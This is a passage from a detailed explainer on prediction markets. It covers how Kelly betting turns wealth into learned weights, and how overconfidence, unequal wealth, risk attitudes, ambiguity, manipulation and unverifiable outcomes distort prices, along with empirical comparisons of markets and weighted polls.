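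Galanis and Mikhalishchev then let traders buy additional noisy signals. When the price has stopped moving, one trader may still find it worthwhile to buy more evidence, and the resulting trade can reveal what that trader already knew. In one example, a contract pays 0, 1, 2 or 3 depending on the state, and both traders value it at 1.5 whatever they have seen. When the unit cost of information is above 4.5, neither trader buys any. Just below 4.5, one trader buys a signal in two of the four states. The other trader can then infer which pair of states is possible and combine this with their own information to work out the exact value. The market's accuracy jumps to its maximum at that point, while the average of two separate forecasts improves gradually as the cost of information falls.

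If a contract pays a different amount in every state, sufficiently cheap information always has this effect. But if a yes-or-no contract pays 1 in at least two states and 0 in at least two others, the price can stay stuck for some distribution of information, however small the cost. In the coin example, suppose everyone starts out 99% sure that the coins match, and seeing either coin alone doesn't change this. Paying even a small amount to check may not be worthwhile, so the price can stay at 0.99 even when the coins differ. The result assumes that traders can't buy a signal that rules out a state for certain.

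Cheaper information doesn't always make a market faster. A trader's price may reveal which states they consider possible, but after buying a signal they may move to a price they would also have chosen in a different situation. The other traders then need another round to tell the two situations apart.

### How wealth becomes a learned weight

When the same people trade on many questions, their wealth depends on their past success. Beygelzimer and colleagues study Kelly bettors who keep all their winnings and bet in a new one-shot market on each question.

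As before, the price is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs, and a bettor with belief b ends up with b/p times their wealth if A is right and (1 − b)/(1 − p) times if B is right. Suppose that two traders each have half the wealth, and their beliefs in A are 0.9 and 0.6. The price is 0.75. If A is right, their shares become

0.5 × 0.9/0.75 = 0.6 and 0.5 × 0.6/0.75 = 0.4.

If B is right, the shares become 0.2 and 0.8. With the same beliefs on the next question, the price would be 0.78 in the first case and 0.66 in the second.

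Bayes' rule would give these figures to an observer who thought that one of the two traders always states the true probability, but didn't know which. The observer's prior for each trader is that trader's initial share of the wealth, which the observer multiplies by the probability the trader gave to what happened. Dividing by the market price makes the shares add up to 1. No organiser has to record forecasts or calculate scores, because the transfers of money do both.

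Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the questions arise. They measure a forecaster's loss on each question as −ln of the probability given to the right answer, and add up the losses. For every trader,

market's total loss ≤ trader's total loss + ln(1/trader's initial share of the wealth).

Each question multiplies a trader's share of the wealth by the probability they gave to the right answer, divided by the probability the market gave to it. After any number of questions, the share is therefore the initial share times e^(market's loss − trader's loss). Since a share can't exceed 1, taking logs proves the inequality.

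With 100 traders who start with equal wealth, the market's total loss exceeds the best trader's by at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6. Over 1,000 questions, that is less than 0.005 per question. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the answers, but it assumes that traders bet by the Kelly rule and take the price as given. If some good forecasters stake their money badly, a less accurate Kelly bettor can win their money and make the market less accurate.

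In a simulation, Beygelzimer and colleagues gave 100 traders equal wealth and fixed beliefs drawn at random between 0 and 1, then let them bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 0.5. The price closely tracked how often the event had occurred so far. After the event had occurred in 10 of the first 15 rounds, wealth was concentrated among traders with beliefs near 2/3, because the bets had moved money to those whose beliefs best fitted the record.

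### Betting a fraction of the Kelly stake

Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a trader who stakes only a fraction f of the Kelly amount behaves exactly like a full Kelly bettor with the belief

f × own belief + (1 − f) × price.

A trader who gives an event a probability of 0.9 and stakes half the Kelly amount at a price of 0.75 bets as if their probability were 0.825. Staking a fraction of the Kelly amount is therefore a way to learn from the price. If a trader's belief rests on the equivalent of 20 observations and they think the market's price rests on 60 others, the right fraction is 20/(20 + 60) = 0.25.

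When traders choose different fractions, each one's belief counts in proportion to their wealth multiplied by their fraction. Traders who doubt their own judgement can choose a smaller fraction, which reduces their influence without their having to tell the organiser anything. Many people would probably be wise to do this. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention an online sports forecasting contest in which the simple average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants.

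A trader who doesn't know which fraction to use can learn it. They treat their own belief and the market price as two forecasters, give each a starting weight of one half, and update these weights by Bayes' rule after each question. The guarantee above means they never lose more than half their wealth by trusting themselves too much.

Fractional betting also makes the market price depend more on recent results than on older ones. When the simulated traders staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth stayed more evenly spread and the price continued to fluctuate. The price matched an average of past results in which each round counted 4% less than the next. This weighting is a disadvantage if the frequency of the event is constant, but useful if it changes over time.

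### Why wealth is different from a log-odds weight

An organiser who estimates log-odds weights from a record of right and wrong votes is trying to combine the voters' evidence. In a Kelly market, wealth instead shifts toward the trader who has forecast best. The market is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as that trader, whereas a good combination of evidence can do better.

In the committee with competences 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, a Kelly market with equal wealth gives the members linear weights of 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which achieve the best possible accuracy of 0.927. If the members keep their winnings from one question to the next, then after the two strong members first disagree, the one who was right has nine times the other's wealth. The next time they disagree, the richer one will usually decide alone, even though the majority of the three weaker members should decide.

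The weaker members also lose influence steadily, because on a typical question their wealth shrinks by about 29% relative to a strong member's. Accuracy therefore drifts down towards 0.900, the accuracy of one strong member, even though every trader has bet sensibly and the traders' wealth correctly reflects who the better forecasters are. Log-odds weights estimated from the same record would settle near 2.197 for the strong members and 0.405 for the others, but wealth ratios keep changing because each new question multiplies them again.

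Wealth depends on calibration as well as competence. A trader who is right 60% of the time but always assigns probability 0.9 to their answer will, over a long series of questions, lose nearly all their money to a trader who always assigns 0.5 to each answer. Estimating the first trader's competence from their record of right and wrong answers would still give 0.6, and so a weight of 0.405.

An organiser who wants to keep using the weaker members' evidence can give everyone the same budget for each new question. This preserves the linear weights but discards the evidence from earlier questions about who is overconfident. The organiser can instead run a new logarithmic market for each question and ensure that everyone has enough money to cover their possible losses. Past winnings then don't affect how far an honest trader moves the price, but the weights again depend on how well traders know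 the strength of their own evidence.

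## When the price gives traders the wrong weight

A trader who misjudges the strength of their own evidence can change the group's decision. Differences in wealth and attitudes to risk can also change it, even if every trader knows their own competence exactly. The organiser sees only the price, so it helps to know how to recognise each problem and what correcting it requires.

### Overconfident traders

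In the five-trader Kelly market of Airiau and colleagues, the traders' beliefs in A were 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, and the price was their mean, 0.52. Suppose one of the traders with a competence of 0.6 and a signal for B acts as if their competence were 0.9. Their belief in A drops from 0.4 to 0.1, the price drops to 2.3/5 = 0.46, and the group chooses B, even though A still has a probability of 0.72 given all five signals. If this trader overrates themselves on every question, the group's accuracy falls from 0.898 to 0.833, slightly above the 0.816 of simple majority.

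The same mistake causes a larger error in a market with successive trades. One trader out of five can move a mean by at most 0.2, but a logarithmic market scoring rule has no such limit. If the other traders trust the overconfident trade, the closing price is 0.30 instead of 0.72.

An organiser who keeps records can spot this trader, because a Kelly stake reveals the belief behind it. If a trader stakes a share s of their wealth on B when the price is p, their belief in A is p(1 − s). Here the trader stakes 78% when the price is 0.46, which implies a belief of 0.10 in A, or 0.90 in B. A trader whose competence really was 0.9 would get fewer than 16 questions out of 20 right only about 4% of the time, so a score of 12 would be a clear warning. But this check needs twenty settled questions and the record-keeping that the organiser hoped to avoid.

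Letting traders keep their winnings and losses, as in the previous section, corrects the problem without records, but it also reduces the influence of honest traders with weak signals. At prices near one half, the overconfident trader loses about a quarter of their wealth on a typical question. A cap on stakes is less effective because it also limits the best-informed trader. With a cap of 60% of wealth and a price of one half, the five traders would stake 0.8 on A and 1.2 on B, so the group would still choose B.

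### Unequal wealth

Now suppose that all five traders judge themselves correctly, but the second has twice as much money as each of the others. This trader's belief of 0.3 counts twice, so the price is 2.9/6 = 0.483 and the group again chooses B. He and Treich (2017), in *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, give a general formula for Kelly bettors:

price = mean belief + (covariance of belief and wealth) ÷ mean wealth.

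In the example, the covariance between wealth and belief is −0.044 and the mean wealth is 1.2, so the price is 0.037 below the mean belief. Wealth that is unrelated to belief causes no bias on average across a large group, but in a group of five the two will nearly always be somewhat correlated by chance.

The organiser can detect the problem by working out each trader's belief from their stake and taking the unweighted average. If this average and the price fall on opposite sides of one half, differences in wealth have decided the outcome. The organiser can fix this by giving everyone the same budget, in play money if necessary, and making sure nobody opens a second account.

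One argument against equal budgets, however, is that richer traders have more reason to do research, as Siemroth (2014) argues in *Why prediction markets work*. Suppose the price is 0.5 and research would raise a trader's competence from 0.5 to 0.7. A risk-neutral trader who then stakes everything expects to gain 40% of their budget. If the research takes effort worth 10, it is worthwhile for someone with a budget of 100 but not for someone with 20. The richer trader ends up better informed and also moves the price further. In one of Siemroth's numerical examples, this reduces the average forecast error by 10 percentage points compared with a market in which nobody can do research.

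The argument fails if rich traders start out with worse opinions than poor ones, as Siemroth acknowledges. It also doesn't apply to the voting model, where everybody already has a signal. An organiser who wants to collect existing knowledge should therefore equalise budgets, while one who wants people to look for evidence might accept some inequality or give everyone a larger budget.

### Attitudes to risk

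When traders are risk-neutral, the price can be far from their mean belief. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considers a large population of such traders, each with a limited budget unrelated to their belief. Because these traders stake their whole budgets, a price of 0.6 means that 60% of them have beliefs above 0.6.

The organiser can infer little from this about how far the beliefs are from 0.6. The mean belief is lowest if 60% of traders are only just above 0.6 and the other 40% are certain of B, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It is highest if 60% are certain of A and the rest are only just below 0.6, which gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. In general, the organiser can infer from a price of p only that the mean belief is between p² and 2p − p². This range is widest at a price of 0.5, where it runs from 0.25 to 0.75, and narrows to about 0.90 to 1.00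 at a price of 0.95.

At the low end of the range, the group can make a serious mistake. Suppose three risk-neutral traders with competences of 0.61 see signals for A, and two traders who are never wrong see signals for B. The price is 3/5 = 0.6 and the group chooses A, although B is certain. Manski also shows that partly adjusting beliefs towards the price doesn't help, because each trader stays on the same side of it as before and stakes the same amount.

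Economists replied that real traders are more risk-averse and disagree less than the result assumes. It depends on risk neutrality and on the spread of beliefs, as Gjerstad points out in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* (2004) and Wolfers and Zitzewitz in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006). Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculate prices for several other attitudes to risk and find that when beliefs are spread evenly over 10 percentage points, the price is usually within one point of the mean belief.

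Wolfers and Zitzewitz also look at the 2004 US presidential election. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost $0.55, and polls found that about 62% of the public thought he was the likelier winner. They fitted various distributions of beliefs to these two figures, and the mean was close to 0.55 in each case. Their method assumes that the traders held the same range of opinions as the public.

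The reply is weaker for a small committee than for an election market. The five traders' beliefs range from 0.3 to 0.9, a spread of 60 points rather than 10. Also, a price close to the mean belief doesn't guarantee a good decision, because the decision depends on the traders' stakes at a price of one half. The next table shows these stakes for traders with the same degree of risk aversion, where 0 means risk-neutral and 1 means a Kelly bettor.

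| Risk aversion | Stake at q = 0.9 | Stake at q = 0.7 | Stake at q = 0.6 | Ratio of 0.9 to 0.6 | Group's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.976 | 0.690 | 0.385 | 2.54 | B |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 4.00 | A |
| 3 | 0.351 | 0.140 | 0.067 | 5.20 | A |

As traders become more cautious, the ratio approaches 5.42, the ratio of the log-odds weights. Shared caution therefore improves the decision, much as the tax on winnings did. An organiser needs to worry only about shared boldness.

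He and Treich prove that the price equals the mean belief for every distribution of beliefs only if traders are Kelly bettors. When beliefs are symmetric around their mean, traders who are bolder than Kelly bettors push the price towards one half, and more cautious ones push it towards 0 or 1. But neither kind can push it across one half if everyone has the same wealth and attitude to risk. If the mean is above one half, each trader below one half is matched by another who is further above it and stakes more. The reverse holds if the mean is below one half. The decision can go wrong when beliefs are lopsided, as they are when one strong voter faces several weak ones.

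Differences in attitude to risk are harder to deal with. *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Prediction Market Accuracy* (He and Treich, 2012) gives an example with two traders whose beliefs are 0.1 and 0.9. If the second is three times as risk-averse as the first, the price is 0.25, and if they swap attitudes, it is 0.75. A trader may stake little because their evidence is weak or because they are risk-averse, and the organiser can't tell which from the market alone. The organiser could get some indication by also asking traders for their beliefs and looking for people who say 0.9 but stake very little.

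Hossain and Okui propose paying people in chances of winning a prize. In a scoring-rule market, this removes the effect of risk attitudes, so each trader moves the price to their belief. In a market that clears once, it would be a mistake, because it would make everyone risk-neutral and the result would be simple majority voting.

Cautious traders may also use the market as insurance. Suppose every trader has a wealth of 100 and will gain another 50 if A is right, perhaps because they own shares in a firm whose product will then sell. Contracts on B pay out when the traders miss this gain, so they buy more of them than their beliefs justify. By He and Treich's formula for Kelly bettors, a mean belief of 0.60 in A then gives A a price of 0.50. In the five-trader market, an outside gain of just over a twelfth of each trader's wealth would be enough to change the decision from A to B. The bias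 disappears if the outside interests average zero and are unrelated to beliefs, so an organiser can reduce it by recruiting people with opposite interests.

### Traders who cannot settle on a probability

So far every trader has had a definite belief, even if it was wrong. But someone facing an unfamiliar question may be able to say only that their competence is between 0.5 and 0.8. An ambiguity-averse trader judges each trade by the worst case within such a range. If this trader sees a signal for A, their belief in A ranges from 0.5 to 0.8. At a price of 0.5, buying A gains nothing in the worst case, so they don't trade and their signal has no weight. Under a scoring rule, such a trader moves the price only if it is outside their range, and then only to the nearest end of the range.

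*Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity* (Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis, 2019) shows how this can stop a market from combining what traders know. Its example is the British referendum on leaving the European Union, which could end in a vote to leave, a vote to stay, or a cancellation. The contract pays 1 if the country votes to leave. The first trader knows only whether the referendum will take place, and the second knows only whether the result will be a vote to stay.

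Suppose the country will vote to leave and the price starts at 0. If the first trader had a definite belief, they would raise the price, and the second would infer that the referendum was going ahead, know the answer, and move the price to 1. But if the first trader's range of beliefs includes a zero probability of leaving, they keep the price at 0. They would do the same if they knew that the referendum was off, so the second trader learns nothing and, being just as uncertain, also leaves the price at 0. The two agree on the wrong price although together they know the answer. They would have reached the right price if the market had started at 1.

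Galanis and colleagues tested this with 288 participants in Paris, who traded in pairs on the colour of a ball from an urn. One version of the contract was worth 100 if the ball was red and 0 otherwise. Some participants knew the number of balls of each colour and others knew only a range. When the price started at 0 and the ball was red, the median closing price was 30 points from the true value if participants knew the numbers and 50 points if they didn't. When the price started at 50, the two groups did not differ significantly.

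The evidence that ambiguity can do harm is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that the starting price causes it is weaker. Among participants who knew only a range, the results for red balls didn't differ significantly between the two starting prices. Even those who knew the numbers typically stopped well short of the right answer.

An organiser could check for this problem by dividing the traders between two markets, one starting at 0.1 and the other at 0.9. If the closing prices are far apart, many traders are probably unwilling to move a price that they can't prove wrong. With a logarithmic market scoring rule, the two markets together could cost the organiser about three and a half times as much as a single market starting at 0.5.

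Galanis and colleagues propose a different contract. In their example, a contract that pays 3 for a vote to leave, 2 for a vote to stay and 1 for a cancelled referendum always works. A first trader who knows that the referendum will take place must value this contract at 2 or more, so the second trader can tell that the referendum hasn't been cancelled. In the experiment, ambiguity made no significant difference with contracts designed this way. But to design such a contract, the organiser has to know how the information is divided among the traders, and Galanis and colleagues confirm in the version published in 2024 that no contract works for every possible division.

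The trading format may also matter. In the experiments in *Information Ambiguity, Market Institutions, and Asset Prices*, ambiguity made prices react too strongly to bad news and too weakly to good news. The effect was smallest in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both post offers, because the two sides erred in opposite directions. Each side needs enough traders for these errors to offset each other.

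### The same evidence counted twice

Suppose a market has three Kelly bettors. The first has a competence of 0.8 and a signal for A. The other two have competences of 0.7 and have read the same newspaper article, which favours B. The mean belief in A is (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.47, so the group chooses B. Together, the two independent pieces of evidence give A a probability of 0.63, but the market counts the article twice, as a weighted vote would.

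Successive trades give the third trader a reason to avoid the mistake. After the first two trades, the price is 0.63. A third trader who realises that the price already reflects the article has nothing to add and should not trade. If they trade on the article anyway, they move the price to 0.42 and lose 8.7 on average when m = 100, whereas a voter who counts shared evidence again loses nothing. But this loss deters traders only if they know, or can guess, what earlier traders have read. It also doesn't help when the article is wrong, because the price then includes the article's error even if traders count the article only once.

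One warning sign is a price that keeps moving the same way for days after one piece of news and then drifts back. The organiser can also ask traders to give a source with each trade. The most direct remedy is to publish the common evidence before trading begins and set the starting price to match, so that traders are paid only for what they add. The organiser must then judge how strong that evidence is, and anyone who planned to profit from finding it will be less inclined to look for evidence next time.

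### Trading to influence the decision

A person who gains from the decision may be willing to lose money in the market. In a scoring-rule market with m = 100, a price of 0.52 and no later trades, someone who believes 0.52 is correct can move the price to 0.49 at an expected loss of only 0.18. If the price were 0.72 and they believed that was correct, moving it to 0.49 would carry an expected loss of 10.9. Prices near one half are therefore very cheap to push across one half. A larger m makes this more expensive but also raises the subsidy.

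Other traders can profit by undoing the push, and researchers long thought they would do so quickly. The economist Colin Camerer placed large bets at racetracks and then cancelled them, and the effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, found much more persistent effects. They chose 817 markets on Manifold, a platform whose play money users could convert into donations to charity. They pushed the price up by 5 percentage points in a random third, pushed it down by 5 points in another third, and left the rest alone.

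The gap between the first two groups started at 10 points and was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. In a smaller experiment on 110 markets that used money convertible into dollars, pushes of 4 points cost less than $16 on average, and the results over six days were broadly similar.

Rasooly and Rozzi explain this with a model in which traders have different beliefs and limited wealth. In a simulation with 11 traders, the group undid only about 40% of a 5-point push to the price, even after the price had settled. Correcting the price further would have required larger bets than the traders wanted to make. A sequential market can combine signals when traders treat the price as evidence, but traders who do this undo even less of the push.

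In the first week, prices moved 47% of the way back in markets where the forecasting site Metaculus covered the same question, compared with 23% in other markets. They moved 33% of the way back in markets with an above-average number of traders, compared with 17% in the rest. These differences are only suggestive, because neither is significant at the 5% level and the researchers didn't assign these features at random.

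The experiment may understate what a manipulator could do, because the researchers traded once and then left, while somebody with a stake could keep defending the new price. It may also overstate the danger, because a 5-point change looks plausible, and Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that much larger ones would persuade fewer people. The traders also had no reason to suspect manipulation. Siemroth describes a model by Hanson and Oprea in which everybody knows that a manipulator may be present. Informed traders then gather better evidence to profit from the manipulator's losses, and the price becomes more accurate on average.

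Laboratory results are mixed as well. In their literature review, Galanis and colleagues report little evidence of successful manipulation in most studies, but mention one experiment in which an uninformed trader could move prices under some conditions. They also describe a trader in a real market who kept up the price of a contract on Hillary Clinton becoming president.

Organisers often average the price over the last day or close the market at a random moment. Both stop a last-minute push but would do little against one made a week earlier. Publishing an independent forecast next to the price seems more promising, given the results for Metaculus, although somebody has to produce it. Barring people with a stake in the decision is the surest protection, but in a firm it may exclude the managers who know most about the question.

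### When the decision determines what becomes known

The bank's credit committee from an earlier section only learns whether an applicant repays if it lends to them. It could still run a market by refunding all trades whenever it refuses a loan. The price is then the probability that the applicant repays given that the bank lends, which can differ from the probability that the applicant would repay if the bank were to lend.

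A firm's decision about whether to hire a contractor shows the difference. A project is equally likely to be healthy or in trouble, and its chance of success is as follows:

| State of the project | Without contractor | With contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| In trouble | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Hiring helps in both cases and raises the overall chance of success from 0.60 to 0.725. But the traders know that the manager will find out how the project is going before deciding. They expect the manager to hire a contractor in 80% of troubled projects and 20% of healthy ones. A project that gets a contractor is therefore probably in trouble, and the contract on success with a contractor costs 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.59. By the same reasoning, the contract on success without one costs 0.78. Both prices are correct forecasts, but a board that compared them would wrongly conclude that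 hiring a contractor lowers the chance of success.

Hanson and other advocates of using markets to make decisions reply that this bias arises only if the decider acts on information that the traders lack. If the manager publishes the project's state or trades on it, and the board decides as soon as it has read the prices, the decision reveals nothing new. In the example, traders who expected the board to follow the prices mechanically and knew nothing about the project's state would set them at 0.725 and 0.60. This defence is good for a firm that can commit to such a process, but weaker when the decision is months away, because traders must then guess what the decider will have learned by then.

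Refunds also weaken the incentive to report bad news. Suppose the bank uses a scoring-rule market with m = 100 and lends if the price is above one half. The price is 0.60, but a trader has good evidence that the probability of repayment is only 0.30. If the trader moves the price to 0.30, the bank refuses the loan and refunds the trade, so the trader earns nothing. If the trader stops at 0.51, the bank makes the bad loan and the trader expects to earn 9.3.

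The bank can solve both problems by leaving some decisions to chance. *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows that honest trading is optimal if every alternative has some chance of being selected and the organiser divides each payment by that chance. If the bank lends to a random 5% of applicants whose price is below one half and multiplies those payments by 20, the trader expects to earn 18.4 by moving the price to 0.30, which beats 9.3. However, the bank must make some loans that it expects to lose money on, and if the applicant unexpectedly repays, the trader owes 1,386 instead of 69. A court cannot use this method, because it would have to convict a random sample of defendants whom it believes innocent.

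### When the answer never becomes known

Courts have a further difficulty, because nobody may ever find out whether the defendant was guilty. The simplest substitute is a contract on something observable, such as whether a panel of experts would later reach the same verdict. Traders then have a reason to predict the panel's verdict, even if they expect it to be wrong.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose using the market's own final forecast as the answer. Traders take turns, and after each turn the market closes with some fixed probability. If the closing price is c, a trader who moved the price from p to r receives

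m × [c × ln(r/p) + (1 − c) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))].

The last few traders receive a fixed fee, because too little new evidence arrives after their reports to judge them by.

This rewards honesty because later traders know everything earlier ones revealed, and more. A trader with a belief of 0.7 can't predict whether later evidence will raise or lower the price, so they expect it to close at 0.7 on average. Moving the price from 0.5 to 0.7 therefore earns them 8.2 on average when m = 100, the same as if the organiser knew the answer.

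Paying traders according to the closing price has the same weakness as peer prediction, because traders can collude. If they all agree to report 0.99 whatever they have seen, the first of them earns 63.7 and the organiser learns nothing. Occasional checks against the truth help, if the organiser can afford them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an investigation will establish the answer, which will then be used instead of the closing price. A trader who has a belief of 0.7 and expects everyone else to say 0.99 should then report 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.961. If all the traders reason like this, each will want to report a little less than the others, and the agreement should break down. But the first trader to break it gains only about 2.5, so a group of friends might well keep to it.

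## What comparisons of markets and weighted polls show

A market spares the organiser from estimating competences only if better-informed traders have more influence on the price. Researchers have compared markets with polls on thousands of real questions, usually by Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25.

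Forecasts that score badly can still serve an organiser who only has to choose between A and B. The one-shot Kelly market with five traders, described earlier, led to the correct choice almost as often as log-odds weighting. But its price stays too close to one half, so its average Brier score is 0.171, worse than the 0.079 for the probability that Bayes' rule gives from the same signals. A study that scored only probabilities would rank this market far below the weighted vote, although the two nearly always lead to the same choice.

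### Random assignment in a forecasting tournament

The cleanest evidence comes from a four-year forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2011. The Good Judgment Project, a university team, ran experiments in it. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, whose lead author was the psychologist Pavel Atanasov, describes one in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. The project assigned people at random to a market or a poll, so differences in accuracy reflect the methods, not the people. It ranked traders by earnings. Poll members stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and the project ranked them by Brier score. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* adds that the teams had up to 15 members and that the analysis left out the project's "superforecasters", the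 top 2% of participants.

In both seasons the market price was more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result. Atanasov writes in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that the polls reduced errors by 10 to 20%, and that a record of about twenty questions was enough to make weighting by skill useful. Twenty right-or-wrong votes would be too few to estimate one voter's competence well, as an earlier section showed. Skill can probably be measured with fewer questions when people state probabilities, and with hundreds of forecasters many of the errors in individual weights cancel out.

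This experiment can't show how much the weights contributed, because the winning polls also had teamwork and two other adjustments. Another experiment, in the tournament's third year, separates the steps. The Good Judgment Project assigned 535 volunteers to a market and required them to state a probability before each order, so the traders and the poll respondents were the same people, looking at the same prices. The data cover 113 yes-or-no questions and about 37,000 completed trades. The project added up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which gives scores twice as large as the method used above, and always saying 0.5 would score 0.5.

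| Forecast | Average score |
|---|---|
| Simple mean of all stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Mean of the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| The same, moved away from one half | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |

Weighting by past accuracy turned a poll that was less accurate than the market into one that was slightly more accurate. The project gave each person a weight between 0.1 and 1 based on their past scores, then raised it to the fourth power, an exponent chosen using earlier years' data. The best forecaster could therefore count 10,000 times as much as the worst. Under log-odds weights, a voter with a competence of 0.99 counts only about eleven times as much as one with a competence of 0.6. The comparison is loose because the project averaged probabilities instead of counting votes, but the much larger spread in its weights suggests that many participants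 added little.

The final step doubles the log-odds of the average, so that 0.7 becomes 0.84. This improves the score but never moves a probability across one half, so it doesn't help an organiser who only has to choose. The final poll scored 0.210 and the market 0.227, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). On this evidence, the market did about as well as explicit weighting and much better than no weighting.

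Moving the market price away from one half did not improve it, although it would have in the one-shot Kelly market, where the price is too cautious. The tournament's traders could see one another's prices, so they had probably already accounted for some of the others' evidence.

The market price left out some of what its traders knew. Averaging it with the weighted beliefs gave significantly better forecasts than the price alone (p = 0.004). The beliefs helped most long before a question closed and when buyers' and sellers' offers were far apart. In the researchers' fitted model, a market with no gap between offers beats the poll by 0.042 on the last day but has no advantage three months earlier. A gap of about 21 cents on the dollar also eliminates the advantage. A small firm asking about next year would probably face both a distant closing date and a wide gap, so it should at least ask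 its traders for their beliefs too.

The experiment may overstate the poll's accuracy, because people could see the market price before they stated a belief. It may also understate the accuracy of markets with real stakes. The project paid a $250 gift card to anyone who took part in at least 25 questions, however well they traded, so a bad bet could only lower their place on the leaderboard.

### Football forecasts and the simple average

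*An Empirical Comparison of Algorithms for Aggregating Expert Predictions* (Dani, Madani and colleagues, 2012) comes closer to testing a choice between two alternatives. It uses forecasts of 1,319 American football games from an online contest with between 625 and 2,231 participants per season. Each forecast earned 100 points minus 400 times its Brier score, so a forecast of 0.5 earned nothing.

The researchers fed these forecasts into a simulated market. Each participant became a Kelly bettor who moved halfway from their own forecast to the price and kept their winnings for the next game. Moving halfway is equivalent to staking half the Kelly amount. The price was therefore a wealth-weighted average of their forecasts, as in the markets that Beygelzimer and colleagues analysed. The next table compares the market's points with those of a simple average and of the "Variance" method, which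 gives less weight to people whose forecasts are further from the group's estimate.

| Method | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 2,561 | 2,574 | 2,562 | 3,298 | 3,371 |
| Simulated market | 3,090 | 2,482 | 2,381 | 3,397 | 3,203 |
| Variance method | 2,979 | 2,660 | 2,627 | 3,498 | 3,456 |
| Best participant | 3,185 | 3,445 | 3,339 | 4,218 | 3,747 |

The simulated market beat the simple average in only two of the five seasons, and its total score was about 1% higher. Four other methods that learned from results each beat the average in two or three seasons, and the best of them scored about 3% more than the average in total. Dani and colleagues suggest that bold forecasters who were right in the first few games gained too much weight and then lost more points than they had earned. A market that lets winnings accumulate can have the same problem.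 The best participant did better than every method, but nobody could have identified that person at the start of the season.

The Variance method beat the simple average every season, even though it doesn't use game results. Like the methods for estimating competence without known answers, it weights people by how closely they agree with a group estimate, then uses the new weights to update that estimate. Its advantage was modest. The researchers tested the advantage for two seasons and report significance only at the 10% level.

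Weights seem to have made no difference when a group only had to pick the winner. The simple average picked the wrong team in 31 to 38% of games, depending on the season. The researchers found no evidence that any of the methods they tested on this measure was consistently better, but they give no separate figure for the simulated market. This fits the earlier finding that weights matter least in large groups. These groups also had more participants than games, which made it hard to learn who deserved more weight.

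Most participants finished with negative scores because they gave extreme probabilities too often. Yet a simple average of their forecasts alone would have earned between 1,763 and 2,717 points a season. Many people who misjudge their own reliability can still produce a useful forecast together, as long as their errors differ.

Two real exchanges entered the 2003 contest by submitting their prices as forecasts. They earned 3,389 and 3,359 points, slightly more than the simple average of all participants and slightly less than the Variance method. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) found a similarly small gap in *Prediction Without Markets*, using 2,017 games from the same contest. The Las Vegas betting market's typical error in predicting the final points difference was 13.3 points, compared with about 13.4 for an unweighted average of the contest's forecasts and 13.7 for a three-parameter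 statistical model based on the teams' recent results.

Goel and colleagues describe these gaps as 1% and 3%, and doubt that they would matter for most political or business decisions. The percentages are small partly because nobody can predict most of what happens in a football game. A baseline that used only which team was playing at home was off by 14.5 points. The poll achieved about nine tenths of the market's improvement over that baseline, and the statistical model achieved two thirds. For the opening revenues of 97 films, a model using the number of screens and web searches achieved 97% of the market's improvement over a baseline.

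The same study tried a crude weighting by confidence. Each week the researchers paid 100 online workers three cents per forecast and averaged only the forecasts of those who called themselves confident. These averages were about as good as the markets at separating likely winners from likely losers, but their calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.02 for Las Vegas. Respondents in both polls may have seen the betting odds before answering, so the polls' similarity to the markets doesn't prove that a poll would do as well if no market existed.

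A direct test of Airiau and colleagues' equivalence would measure people's competences, then have the same people vote and trade on new questions, and count how often the weighted vote and the price favoured the same alternative. Neither the tournament nor the football studies did this. The tournament used the same people for both methods but scored their probabilities. Dani and colleagues simulated the trading, so their study can't show whether real people stake their money like Kelly bettors.

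### How accurate the large exchanges are

Real-money markets have since become much larger. *The Wisdom of the Crowds* (Lux and Sapozhnikov, 2026) reports that trading in prediction markets reached nearly $64 billion in 2025 and was on course for $325 billion in 2026. Much of the evidence about their accuracy concerns elections. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compares Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, with statistical models during the last month of the 2024 US campaign. The table shows average daily Brier scores.

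| Contests | Kalshi | FiveThirtyEight | The Economist | Traded on Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency, national | 0.185 | 0.252 | 0.252 | $168 million |
| Presidency, 56 states and districts | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.046 | $48 million |
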